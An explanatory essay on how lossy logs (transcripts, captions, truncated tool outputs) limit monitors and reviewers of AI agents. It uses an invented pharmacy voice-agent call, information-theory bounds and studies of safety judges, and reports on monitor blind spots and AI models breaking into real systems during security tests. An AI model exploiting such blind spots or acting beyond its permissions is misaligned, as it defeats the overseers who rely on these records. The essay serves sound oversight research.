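# Overseeing AI agents whose logs are lossy summaries of what they perceived

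## What an agent perceives and what its log keeps

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in steps, using tools, a screen, a voice channel or a body. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more it acts directly in the world, toward long-range goals and with little human direction. A program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues the refund has a good deal of agency, whereas an image classifier has hardly any. Most current agents consist of a model, usually a language model that may also accept sound or images, and a harness, the code around the model that prepares its inputs, runs its tool calls and writes its logs. Much of the literature calls the harness "scaffolding".

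People seldom watch an agent while it works. They, or other models acting for them, read a log afterwards, such as a transcript of a phone call, a list of tool calls, or a caption in place of a picture. The log is usually lossy, meaning that nobody can recover the original from it. An agent may act on a tone of voice, a small figure in a screenshot, or the four-hundredth line of a program's output, and its log may contain none of these. Anyone who judges the agent by that log then has different evidence than the agent had.

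### Who reads the records

Monitoring is the routine reading of records to flag harmful or mistaken conduct. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how developers monitor the agents they use in-house. A model called a monitor reads transcripts of finished actions and flags the suspicious ones. Human reviewers then examine flagged transcripts and decide how to respond. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's disclosures that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. After automated filtering and AI summarisation, people select and read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in two thousand.

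An audit checks whether an agent or its monitoring meets a standard. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers outside assessors who would work inside AI companies and could check whether the monitors cover enough activity and catch what is harmful. The paper tells assessors to expect faults, including incomplete monitoring records.

An incident review tries to establish what happened and why after harm or a near miss. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into features of the system (its training, prompts and harness), features of the context (the task, the tools and the available information) and errors in the agent's observation, understanding, decisions or actions. To attribute an incident to an error of observation, an investigator has to know what the agent could have observed.

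A review Anthropic published in September 2026 gives an idea of the scale. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but its search for transcripts to scan had missed some. A fourth incident turned up in August, after the company began gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first pass had flagged.

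Anthropic also shifted part of the blame from the test set-up to the models. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It then re-ran the models from points inside the recorded transcripts, with the evidence altered, and concluded that their reasoning had been biased against considerable evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic could run this experiment because the transcripts still contained the tool outputs the models had received.

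### From the world to the record

The example from here on is an invented call to a pharmacy that lets an AI agent answer its phone, but the setting is real. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reported in November that Amazon's cloud business now offers agents that handle patients' incoming calls on their own, including prescription requests. *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency* (Alfred, 2026) described delays, incorrect information and privacy concerns at a chain that had adopted AI.

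When a caller speaks, the microphone and phone line produce a raw capture, which is whatever a sensor recorded before any processing. The harness turns the raw capture into the model input, which is exactly what the model receives. Some voice agents use speech recognition software (ASR) to convert the sound to text for the model, while others give the model the sound itself. Harnesses also shrink photographs to a standard size, truncate long tool outputs and keep only a few frames of a video. The model acts on the input it receives by speaking or calling a tool, in this case one that submits a refill order. The order changes the environment state, which is the condition of the files, accounts or objects the agent works on. The recorded observations, messages and actions of one run make up its trajectory.

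A harness can make its record at any point in the chain from raw capture to model input to action. A call recording copies the raw capture, a saved prompt copies the model input, and a list of tool calls copies only the actions. The record may therefore hold more than the model had if it is made early in the chain, or less if it is made later.

Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep all the inputs and outputs of the model and of every harness component. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes much the same practice, with structured entries for each model call, tool call and use of memory. These entries are then used for debugging, compliance audits and analysis after incidents. Some research systems come close to this. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026), a test of agents that learn from video demonstrations, saves every request to the model, with its text and images in their original order,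 and the model's full response. *Auditable Agents* (2026), by contrast, treats logs that are missing, or that no longer match the run they describe, as a normal condition of deployment.

### Where information drops out

Information can drop out at capture, in conversion to text, at retention and at reading.

The sensor and where it points limit what can be captured. A camera misses whatever is outside its frame, and a screenshot shows only one window at one moment. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that operates a browser and logs snapshots of it. The snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, gives an example in which the agent's own figure for its holding is 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The agent's log cannot expose that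 discrepancy without an outside record to compare it with.

Converting a sound or an image to text replaces it with words about it. Pharmacists dealt with this problem long before AI. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory points out that when a nurse takes down a spoken order and phones it through, the pharmacist depends on both the nurse's transcription and the nurse's pronunciation. One patient received erythromycin instead of azithromycin after someone misheard an order. The loss can be harder to notice with images. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a run in which an agent working on a reimbursement task misread a grade B on a worksheet as an A. About fifty steps later, it applied a 100% allowance where the rules required 80%, and then it entered an inflated amount. A log of only the agent's words would look coherent, because the allowance and the amount are consistent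 with a grade A, and the mistake would be visible only in the screenshot.

Zhao and colleagues judged that 145 of the 270 failed runs they collected involved at least one critical fact that could not be established without visual evidence. They selected benchmark runs whose images had been kept, so the figure is not an estimate for agents in commercial use. Still, someone reading only text would be unable to diagnose a high proportion of these failures.

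At the retention stage, a record that could exist is lost or never made. Chan and colleagues note that a company operating an agent can in principle access its inputs but may choose not to store them, out of respect for users' privacy. Records can also be lost by accident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting intended for internal use disabled both the blocking of dangerous conversations and the logging of those the filters flagged. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could run a model over every human turn from the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. A screen agent's inputs can't be reviewed later in this way if the images are gone, because nobody can go back for a screenshot of an interface that has since changed, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes.

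Information can still be lost at the last stage, when the log is read, even if the log is complete. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that piecing together what a group of agents did can be a heavy burden for a human reviewer, even when every action is logged and legible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that an exhaustive trace may be unintelligible to the user it concerns. A monitor that accepts only text will also miss any images in the log.

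### Three mismatches in one phone call

These losses matter most to oversight when the log differs from what the model received. This can happen when the log omits information the model used, omits information that was available to the model, or includes information the model never received.

Suppose the caller asks for a refill and gives the strength as fifteen milligrams. The model processes the audio directly and correctly orders fifteen, but separate ASR software writes "fifty" in the log. The pharmacy keeps no audio, so the sound that determined the order was *used but not recorded*. A reviewer who compares the transcript with the order sees a request for fifty and an order for fifteen, and blames the agent, although the only mistake was in the transcription. People also confuse these two numbers when listening. NCC MERP's *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with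 Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions* advises anyone dictating a dose of fifty milligrams to add "five zero" so that nobody takes it for fifteen.

The log would look the same if the caller really had said fifty and the agent got it wrong. A reviewer can't tell from the text which happened, and so can't tell whether to fix the transcription software or the agent. It is worse if the model and the ASR software both mistake "fifteen" for "fifty", because the transcript and the order then agree and the reviewer has no reason to look twice.

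Suppose the caller's speech is slurred. That can be a sign of a stroke, or of having already taken too much medicine, and a pharmacist who noticed it would stop and ask. The transcript shows an ordinary request in tidy sentences. The agent places the order without asking about the slurring, and the reviewer sees nothing wrong and clears it. The slurring was *available but not recorded*, so the reviewer can't see what the agent should have acted on. This mismatch tends to hide omissions, because an agent that ignores a warning takes no odd action that would prompt a second look.

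The transcript also doesn't show whether the model received the caller's audio or only the ASR text, and who was at fault depends on this. If the model received the audio, it failed to respond to a warning in its input. If it received only the text, it never got the warning, and whoever designed the harness that way is responsible. If an agent had responded to the slurring, say by refusing the refill and urging the caller to get medical help, its behaviour would look erratic in a transcript that omits the slurring.

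For a second medicine, the caller sends in a photograph of a paper prescription. The pharmacy archives the photograph at full resolution, but the harness shrinks it before passing it to the model, and the decimal point in "2.5 mg" disappears. The agent orders 25 mg. The reviewer opens the archived image, reads 2.5 and concludes that the model misread a clear figure or made one up. But the full-resolution image was *recorded but never received by the model*. The pharmacy may then replace the model and keep the resize setting, which will go on causing errors. Agents that work only with text can fail in the same way. Ezell and colleagues mention a software engineering agent that fails to correct a bug because a fault in its harness keeps it from seeing all the error messages in the terminal. A reviewer with the full terminal output would think that agent was careless.

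Keeping more raw data helps with the first two mismatches. It doesn't help with the third, and can even create it, unless the harness also keeps the model input or at least records how it changed the original.

A record's fidelity depends on the question being asked, because it is measured by how much the record preserves of what matters to that question. The transcript of the pharmacy call may be adequate for checking whether the agent asked for a date of birth but useless for finding out whether the caller sounded ill. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* takes the same approach to trading agents and derives the signals to record from the questions reviewers have to answer.

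### Why records hold less than agents receive

The most obvious reason to log a summary is to save storage. Sound, images and sensor readings take up far more room than the text that replaces them, and an agent that works through a screen may take a new screenshot at every step. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests storing cropped regions of a screenshot, or only the changes from one frame to the next.

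Privacy is also a reason to log less. A recording of the pharmacy call contains the caller's voice, name and medicines, and perhaps someone else talking in the room. *When Agents Act Unwatched* objects to logging everything partly because an exhaustive trace can gather more data about workers and users than is needed to resolve a dispute. Some customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements under which the developer stores none of their data by default, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may then be impossible.

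Text is also easy to search. Anthropic first searched its 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which ordinary software can find quickly in text. No comparably simple search will find slurred speech in recordings.

Finally, many monitors process only text, and cost makes that hard to change. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, running the most capable monitors over all traffic is very expensive, so developers often apply cheaper ones broadly and reserve the stronger ones for riskier activity. When a log is routinely checked only by a text monitor, stored images and audio cost money and go unexamined, so they are an obvious thing to cut. An investigator may need them much later, for a question the monitor was never used to answer. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026 and came to light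 in August. If its transcripts had been subject to the 30-day default that Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 for the inputs and outputs Anthropic stores, they would have been deleted by early spring.

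## How much a monitor loses when the log is incomplete

Information theory uses mutual information to set a limit on what anyone can learn from a log. Let H be some fact about harm, such as whether an agent ordered the wrong dose, and let X be the model input. The mutual information I(H;X) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about H. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. I(H;X) is zero if X has no bearing on H and highest if X settles the question.

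### A ceiling for every reader

Suppose the harness writes the log L from X and nothing else. X covers everything the model received during the run, including its own earlier messages and tool calls, which the harness feeds back to it. L may be an excerpt, a caption or a summary, and the harness may introduce random errors in writing it. In every case

I(H;L) ≤ I(H;X).

This is the data-processing inequality. Processing the input X can preserve or lose information about harm H but can't add any, because the log L is connected to H only through X. For the same reason, the verdict of a monitor that reads only L can't carry more information about H than L does.

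The exception is when the log has a source other than X. For instance, the pharmacy's archived photograph came from the raw capture, while the model received a shrunken copy. The limit on I(H;L) is then the information the raw capture carries about H, which can make I(H;L) larger than I(H;X).

A monitor can also look beyond the log. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a slide deck to the group its user named. The group includes an outside address, which appears only in the membership list. A monitor that looks up the list can find a leak that it could not find by reading the trajectory alone.

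### Sufficient for one question, useless for another

A log is sufficient for a question if P(H|L) = P(H|X), meaning that an ideal reader would give H the same probability after reading the log as after reading the full model input. Such a log omits nothing that bears on the question, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. A log is useless for a question if P(H|L) = P(H), meaning that the reader still has only the base rate after reading it.

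The same log can be sufficient for one question and uninformative for another. A list of the pharmacy agent's tool calls is enough for a monitor to find out whether the agent submitted the same refill twice. But the list doesn't help the monitor judge whether someone in the background was telling the caller what to answer. The monitor's estimate of that stays at the base rate for all calls, although the audio might make the answer obvious.

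A transcript with many errors can still be good enough for some tasks. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) examined why a high word error rate did little harm to software that detects Alzheimer's disease from a person's description of a picture. (Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.) The most common errors were mostly in words such as "the" and "of", which matter little for that task. Even a perfect transcript can be insufficient, because it leaves out tone of voice. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) describes a patient who answered "No." twice in one call, once with audible frustration and once without.

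Overseers seldom know all their questions in advance, so they would like to know when one log is better than another for every question. The statistician David Blackwell answered this for what he called experiments, meaning any source of evidence about an unknown state. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he called one experiment more informative than another if a decision-maker using it can do at least as well in any decision. This holds whenever someone could produce the second experiment's results from the first's by discarding detail or adding noise. Blackwell also proved the converse for questions with two possible answers, and he gave a general proof in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

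We can apply some numbers from QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* to logs. Suppose a detailed log can look alarming, unclear or calm, with chances of 60%, 30% and 10% for a harmful run and 10%, 30% and 60% for a harmless one. A coarser log has no "unclear" category, so the harness assigns those runs to the other two by coin toss. A harmful run then looks alarming 75% of the time, and a harmless one 25% of the time. Anyone with the detailed log can always do at least as well as someone with the coarser log, because they could toss the same coin and copy that person's decisions, while nobody with the coarser log can undo the toss. If harmful and harmless runs were equally common, the chance of harm would be 86% after an alarming detailed log and 75% after an alarming coarser one.

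For a yes-or-no question such as "was this run harmful?", one log is at least as good as another if, at every false-alarm rate, the best possible monitor using the first log misses no more harmful runs than the best possible monitor using the second.

Many pairs of logs can't be ranked. A transcript is better than a list of tool calls for some questions and worse for others, and nobody could reconstruct either from the other. Comparing totals of mutual information doesn't solve this because, as QuantEcon points out, a source can have higher mutual information without ranking higher in Blackwell's order. A log could be more informative about harm on average, because it makes ordinary runs easy to clear, but still be worse for deciding whether to shut an agent down.

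### Ten thousand runs

In an invented example, an agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful. With the full log, the monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs and 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones. The harness then switches to a shorter log that omits the decisive cue from 40 of the harmful runs. Those 40 now look harmless, so the monitor flags them at its false-alarm rate of 2% and catches 0.8 of a run on average. It still catches 90% of the other 60, or 54.

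| | Full log | Shorter log |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged | 90 | about 55 |
| Harmful runs missed | 10 | about 45 |
| False alarms | 198 | 198 |
| Harmful share of flagged runs | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful share of unflagged runs | 0.10% | 0.46% |
| Correct verdicts, all runs | 97.9% | 97.6% |

The monitor misses more than four times as much harm when the log is incomplete, and the people who run it would have trouble noticing. Total flags fall from 288 to 253, and they could easily take that drop as a sign that the agent has improved.

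Lowering the monitor's threshold for flagging runs would cause many false alarms. Because the 40 runs look like harmless ones, the monitor can only catch a larger share of them by flagging the same share of the harmless runs. Even if it caught all of the other 60, it would need to catch 30 of the 40 to get back to 90 catches. At that rate, 75%, it would also flag 7,425 harmless runs.

The 40% is an assumption, and so is the idea that nothing else in those runs reveals the harm. If partial traces remain, the monitor will catch more than 55. But the example understates false alarms, because a shorter log can also drop a cue that explains odd but proper behaviour, like the slurred speech that would justify refusing a refill. If that happened in 1% of the harmless runs and the monitor flagged all 99 of them, false alarms would rise from 198 to about 295.

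### A second reader of the same log

A second reader can catch harm that the first one overlooked. Suppose the second is as good as the first, their mistakes are independent, and either can raise a flag. The pair catches 99% of the 60 harmful runs whose cue survives, or about 59, and flags about 4% of the other 40, or one or two. The number of harmful runs flagged rises from 55 to 61, and false alarms nearly double, to 392. With the full log, the same pair would have caught 99 harmful runs.

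The second reader can't recover the missing cue because its verdict also comes from L. Any number of such verdicts combined can provide at most I(H;L) of information about H. A reader who knows more about pharmacies may make better use of the log, but still can't tell which of two callers was slurring if their transcripts are the same.

Biologists who count animals from aircraft distinguish perception bias from availability bias. *Refining estimates of availability bias to improve assessments of the conservation status* explains that perception bias occurs when an observer misses an animal that was in view, and availability bias when the animal was underwater and nobody could have seen it. A second observer helps with perception bias. *Errors in aerial survey count data* analysed surveys in which one observer missed about 36% of the sightings that another recorded from the same side of the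 aircraft.

Correcting for availability bias requires evidence from outside the survey or log. *The Devil We Don't Know*, a study of giant devil rays in the Mediterranean, corrected its counts with data from three tagged rays, which had spent about 49% of daylight hours close enough to the surface to be visible. The correction helps estimate how many rays the survey missed, but not where they were. Overseers could similarly keep the full model input for a random sample of runs. This would show them roughly how often the ordinary log omits a decisive cue, but they still couldn't identify the harmful runs outside the sample.

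### Why average accuracy hides the loss

In the example, the share of correct verdicts falls by only about a third of a percentage point, because 99% of the runs are harmless and the monitor handles them as before. A monitor that never flagged anything would score 99%, better than either version. Mutual information is more sensitive to the loss. For an ideal reader who could identify every harmful run from the model input, dropping the cue in 40 of the 100 harmful runs cuts the information about harm by nearly half, from 0.081 to 0.043 bits per run.

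An average over the contents of a log can hide the loss of a small but important detail. If a transcript of a 300-word call has one wrong word, its word error rate is only 0.3%. But if that word is "fifty" where the caller said "fifteen", the transcript is misleading on the question that matters most. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that missing filler words have little impact, while a missing negation may change the meaning. The problem can be more extreme with images. A decimal point four pixels wide and four high takes up less than a hundred-thousandth of a full high-definition screenshot, so losing it would hardly change a measure of average image quality.

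*A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) argues that evaluation should directly measure the consequences of errors in the setting where they occur, as well as overall recognition accuracy. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, partly does this by scoring transcription separately on key entities. Among agents that convert speech to text before the model processes it, this score had a correlation of 0.93 with their task completion rate. The correlation doesn't prove that transcription errors caused the failures, but it suggests checking a log's key entities first, because if a task depends on a few names and numbers, a verdict on the agent's work probably does too.

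### What a real reader can use

The data-processing inequality and Blackwell's ordering bound the performance of an ideal reader, who has unlimited computing power and weighs all evidence correctly. Real monitors fall short of that ideal, and may do better with a good summary than with everything the agent perceived.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the prediction methods a reader has available. For example, an encrypted message in principle contains as much information as the plain text, because unlimited computation would decipher it, but in practice nobody can use it without the key. By this measure, decrypting a message increases the information, and summarising a log can too. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the processing only makes existing information more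 usable, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains.

More evidence can also leave a reader worse off if they weigh it wrongly. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example that amounts to a bet. It pays 20 if a certain statement is true and costs 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only if the statement is more than 60% likely. Weak evidence should raise a person's estimate from 50% to about 56%, which is still too low to justify the bet. Someone who overreacts raises their estimate to 62.5%, takes the bet and loses about 1.9 on average. Without the evidence, they would have declined and lost nothing. A monitor that overreacts to suspicious-looking details could likewise do better with a log that omits them.

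Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, apply this kind of analysis to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They prove that the accuracy an ideal monitor gains from seeing the reasoning as well as the prompt is at most the square root of twice the mutual information between the reasoning and the property of interest, given the prompt. The gain is therefore zero when that information is zero. Even when the information is positive, a real monitor may fail to use it, which Anwar and colleagues attribute to two errors. The monitor may misjudge what output the reasoning will lead to, or it may fail to recognise the property even when it knows the output. They expect the second error to dominate with current models. A better monitor can reduce both errors but cannot raise the upper bound.

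Length alone can widen the gap between real and ideal readers. *Classifier Context Rot* tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, all since superseded, as monitors of coding agents. The models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens (word fragments that models process) of harmless activity came first. An ideal reader would have lost nothing, since the evidence was still there. Adding another kind of evidence can also cause a monitor to miss more. Setia and colleagues found that a judge with both the trajectory and the environment state missed more harm than one with the state alone.

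In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) got better results by shortening what the judge reads. One model extracted the relevant facts from a full transcript of simulated bank transfers into a ledger, and a second model, the judge, scored the run for suspicion from 1 to 5 using only the ledger. On transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, a monitor that read everything gave harmful and harmless runs nearly the same average score. With the ledger, the averages differed by more than 1.5 points for most of the violations tested. But the ledger sometimes described events so neutrally that the judge no longer recognised a harmful pattern. The first model also had instructions on what to look for, written for each type of violation. If a developer kept the ledger and deleted the transcript, reviewers who later had new questions could use only the facts that the first model had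 extracted.

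## Voice agents overseen through transcripts

A voice agent may be a pipeline, in which automatic speech recognition (ASR) software writes text for a language model and another program speaks the reply, or a speech-to-speech agent, in which one model takes in and produces audio. Reviewers usually get a written transcript in both cases, but the two transcripts are different kinds of evidence.

In a pipeline, the model's input is the transcript, so the transcript is enough to judge the model's reasoning but not to find out what the caller said. A speech-to-speech model doesn't work from the transcript, so mismatches like those in the pharmacy call can occur.

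### A transcript the agent did not act on

In OpenAI's speech-to-speech interface, a separate speech recognition model transcribes the caller, according to the company's reference, *Realtime*. OpenAI warns that the transcript may diverge from the main model's interpretation and tells developers to treat it as a "rough guide". The two models run independently, so the transcript of a question may arrive after the agent has answered it.

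The interface also makes a text-only log the easy option, because the server's messages about each turn include everything except the audio, which the harness has to request separately. The audio is worth requesting because the harness can get the version produced after noise cancellation. That version is closer to the model's input than a phone-line recording, which may contain a background voice that the noise filter removed.

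OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives examples of transcripts that diverge from what the agent understood. One transcript reads "I had otoo accident", while the agent correctly replies about an auto accident. In a demonstration with an insurance agent, the ASR model left out the words "this is important". It also wrote the caller's name once as "Minhaj ul Haq" and once in Arabic script, although the agent then spelled it correctly in the second case. A reviewer can easily spot an error like "otoo", but a wrong word that makes sense is more likely to mislead them, especially if the agent acts on the request without repeating it.

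OpenAI's remedy, which it calls out-of-band transcription, is to have the speech-to-speech model also write the transcript. After each turn, the harness sends the model a second request to transcribe the caller's latest words exactly, and keeps the answer out of the conversation. In OpenAI's examples, this cost 3 to 5 times as much as the separate ASR model when the request covered only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it included the whole conversation. With the whole conversation, the model can use earlier turns to get a name right.

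This should reduce mismatches caused by two models processing speech differently. But the second request is a new run under different instructions, and its output needn't match how the model interpreted the audio the first time. In one turn of the demonstration, the second run transcribed the caller as spelling out "M-I-N-H, H-O-Q-U-E", while the agent replied "Thank you, Minhajul Hoque". The separate ASR model's transcript agreed with the agent. OpenAI has since changed its recommended ASR model, and its *Realtime transcription* tells developers to start with gpt-live-transcribe. A better ASR model will make fewer mistakes, but its transcript still won't be a record of what the acting model received.

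It is less clear how Google's equivalent, the Gemini Live API, produces its transcripts. Google's *Gemini Live API reference* describes transcription as "independent of the model turn", which refers only to the order in which the transcript and the reply arrive. In *Gemini Live API*, a post on Google's developer forum, Sathurshanath reported saying "My wifi doesn't work" and getting a transcript that read "My wife isn't well", even though the agent answered the question about the wifi. Other developers described the same problem with later versions. One wrote that spoken Chinese could appear in the transcript as Japanese or Korean, but that the words were correct when the model passed them to a tool. That developer guessed that speech and transcript go through different channels.

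*Gemini-3.1-flash-live-preview*, another post on the forum, contains evidence against that guess. Its author found that the same audio used the same number of tokens whether or not the harness requested a transcript, and inferred that the transcript comes from audio the main model has already processed. But the interface returned a transcript on every turn regardless of the setting. The test may therefore have compared two runs that both included transcription, so it doesn't settle where the transcript comes from. Either way, the transcript can mislead a reviewer. If a transcription error makes it appear that a caller's wife is ill, an agent that offers router advice looks callous, although it did exactly what the caller wanted.

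Some transcripts also leave out information by design. Google's *Live transcription with Gemini Live API* describes a transcription model that a developer could run alongside an agent. The model transcribes verbatim by default, but an optional "smart" mode removes filler words, stuttering and false starts, and applies the speaker's own corrections. If a pharmacy caller says "fifteen, no, sorry, fifty", the smart transcript might read simply "fifty". The reviewer then can't see that the caller was unsure of the dose, which would have prompted a pharmacist to check it.

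### Replies the caller never heard

The agent's side of the transcript can be wrong too, because these models generate speech faster than the harness plays it. When a caller interrupts, the harness may still have several sentences left to play. Suppose the pharmacy agent's reply is "Your refill is on its way. Don't take it with ibuprofen", and the caller interrupts after the first sentence. A log of the generated text would include a warning that the caller never heard.

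With OpenAI's interface, the harness can report how many milliseconds of the reply it played. The server then cuts the audio at that point and deletes its entire transcript of the reply, including the sentence the caller heard, so that the model's context contains no text the caller hasn't heard. A harness that logged the text as it arrived still has the whole reply, including the warning. A reviewer needs both that log and the cut-off time to work out what the caller was told.

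Google's server cancels the rest of the reply but keeps what it has already sent to the harness. The harness may not have played all of that, so the model's history may include the ibuprofen warning even if the user didn't hear it, and the model may have no reason to repeat it. The server also discards any pending tool calls and sends a notice identifying them. If the log keeps the calls but not the notices, it may show a refill order that never went through.

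### Words nobody spoke

Speech recognition software sometimes writes whole sentences that have no basis in the audio. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, on speakers with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. As of 2023, about 1% of its transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. They classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for instance because they added violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common for people whose speech contained long silences. A pharmacy caller who speaks haltingly because of a stroke may therefore get a less reliable transcript than other callers, even though this is the caller a reviewer most needs to know about.

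Newer models can do this too, as an example in OpenAI's guide to out-of-band transcription shows. In a sample run, the first transcription request contained no audio, according to the token counts printed with it. The instructions told the model to return nothing for an empty turn, but it returned "Hello. How can I help you today?", and the program printed this as the caller's words. The separate ASR model, which did receive the audio, wrote "Hello". A single run doesn't show how often this happens, but token counts are worth logging because they let a reviewer check whether there was any audio behind a line of transcript.

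Invented text is hardest to detect when the audio is gone. Medical scribe programs listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, whose scribe was based on Whisper, erased the original recordings for "data safety reasons". Nobody could check a doubtful transcript against the conversation after that. Laws on voice recordings can give companies a further reason to delete them.

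Later research on scribes has mostly not closed this gap, because it is easier to check a note against a transcript than against what people said. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences for Asgari and colleagues' (2025) study of model-written notes, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The notes were written from transcripts, so these rates cover the summarising step but not anything the speech recognition software invented or missed before it. A doctor who reads the note straight after the visit can catch some of those errors from memory, but an investigator reading it a year later can't.

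### How transcription affects a safety judge

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) measured how well a model judges the safety of a conversation from an imperfect transcript. The study started with 100 harmless synthetic conversations of 3 to 10 turns. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, in eight categories such as harassment, deception and self-harm, and at five levels of severity from a barely noticeable hint to an explicit threat. Text-to-speech software then generated the new turn in the original speaker's voice. This produced 24,000 conversations, each with one unsafe turn. As a check, five people listened to a sample and recognised 97% of the unsafe conversations, but also marked 15% of the harmless ones as unsafe.

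Each judge scored conversations from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). For each severity level i, Ivry and Watanabe took the average score of the harmless originals, s₀, and subtracted the average score of the unsafe versions, sᵢ. They defined sensitivity as the smallest of the five differences:

sensitivity = min (s₀ − sᵢ), for i = 1 to 5.

A sensitivity of 0.4 means unsafe conversations scored 0.4 lower on average than harmless ones, even at the level where the judge did worst. A value of zero or less means the judge failed to separate at least one level from harmless conversation. Sensitivity doesn't measure how many unsafe conversations a monitor would miss at a given threshold.

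The text-only judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its sensitivity was 0.457 on exact transcripts, 0.282 on transcripts from the large version of Whisper and 0.288 on those from the smaller Base version. The word error rate on the unsafe turns was only 1.95% for large Whisper and 5.27% for Base, yet the judge did no worse with Base. Ivry and Watanabe selected the best of five prompting strategies for each combination of judge and transcript, so the drop in sensitivity isn't the result of an unsuitable prompt.

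They attribute the fall in sensitivity to how few words make a turn unsafe, since a few transcription errors can remove them. This is plausible and fits the earlier point about rare words and averages, but they didn't test it separately. Sensitivity would also fall if transcription errors made the harmless conversations look worse. The judge still ranked the severity levels almost as well as before, so a developer who tested only the ranking would have noticed little change. The speech was synthetic and easy to transcribe, and a real phone line would probably cause more errors.

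The effect varied by judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text alone, fell from 0.08 on exact transcripts to 0.015 on transcripts from large Whisper. MiniCPM-o 4.5 improved from −0.127 to 0.226, which is hard to explain. A developer would have to test the intended judge on the transcripts it will receive.

Adding audio, which should make up for a poor transcript, gave several judge models no real gain in sensitivity over an exact transcript alone. Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity was 0.229 with text and 0.231 with text and audio, though it ranked severity better with both. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.28 on text with or without audio, and only 0.154 on audio alone. MiniCPM's sensitivity was negative with exact text, with audio and with both. MERaLiON was an exception, doing best on audio alone, at 0.23.

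None of these models came near the text judge's score of 0.457 on exact transcripts. But a deployed monitor doesn't get exact transcripts, and with Whisper's transcripts the text judge scored only about the same as Audio Flamingo. Ivry and Watanabe also report a second set of results in which some of the same audio models score much lower, including −0.114 for Qwen2-Audio with both inputs. The comparisons between audio models are therefore less reliable than the drop in the text judge's sensitivity.

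Ivry and Watanabe also tested whether the audio judges used anything besides the words. They reversed the sound within 160-millisecond segments, which makes speech unintelligible but preserves its length and its pattern of loud and soft. Some effects of the way people spoke survived this masking. The effect on MERaLiON's sensitivity was −0.055 with clear speech and −0.088 with masked speech, and Qwen2-Audio's ordering of severity still shifted by −0.076. Audio Flamingo's sensitivity hardly changed in either condition. At least two of the models therefore responded to more than words, but the negative signs indicate that this didn't make them better judges.

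### Transcripts and audio on a real platform

In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), who develop moderation models at TikTok, compared transcript and audio inputs on real material from the platform. One model received an ASR transcript and contextual metadata, and others received the audio with the same metadata. The test set for sexual violations contained about 45,500 items, 12% of them violations, and the test set for violence contained about 117,400, 8% of them violations. At least three people labelled each item.

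The measure was PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. It summarises what share of the flagged items are real violations as the flagging threshold drops to catch more of them. A perfect model scores 1, and random flagging scores about 0.12 on the first set and 0.08 on the second. The table gives 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Input | Sexual violations | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 (0.402–0.495) | 0.559 (0.520–0.599) |
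| Audio, model backbone frozen | 0.488 (0.442–0.534) | 0.562 (0.525–0.602) |
| Audio, whole model adapted | 0.554 (0.509–0.599) | 0.580 (0.542–0.619) |

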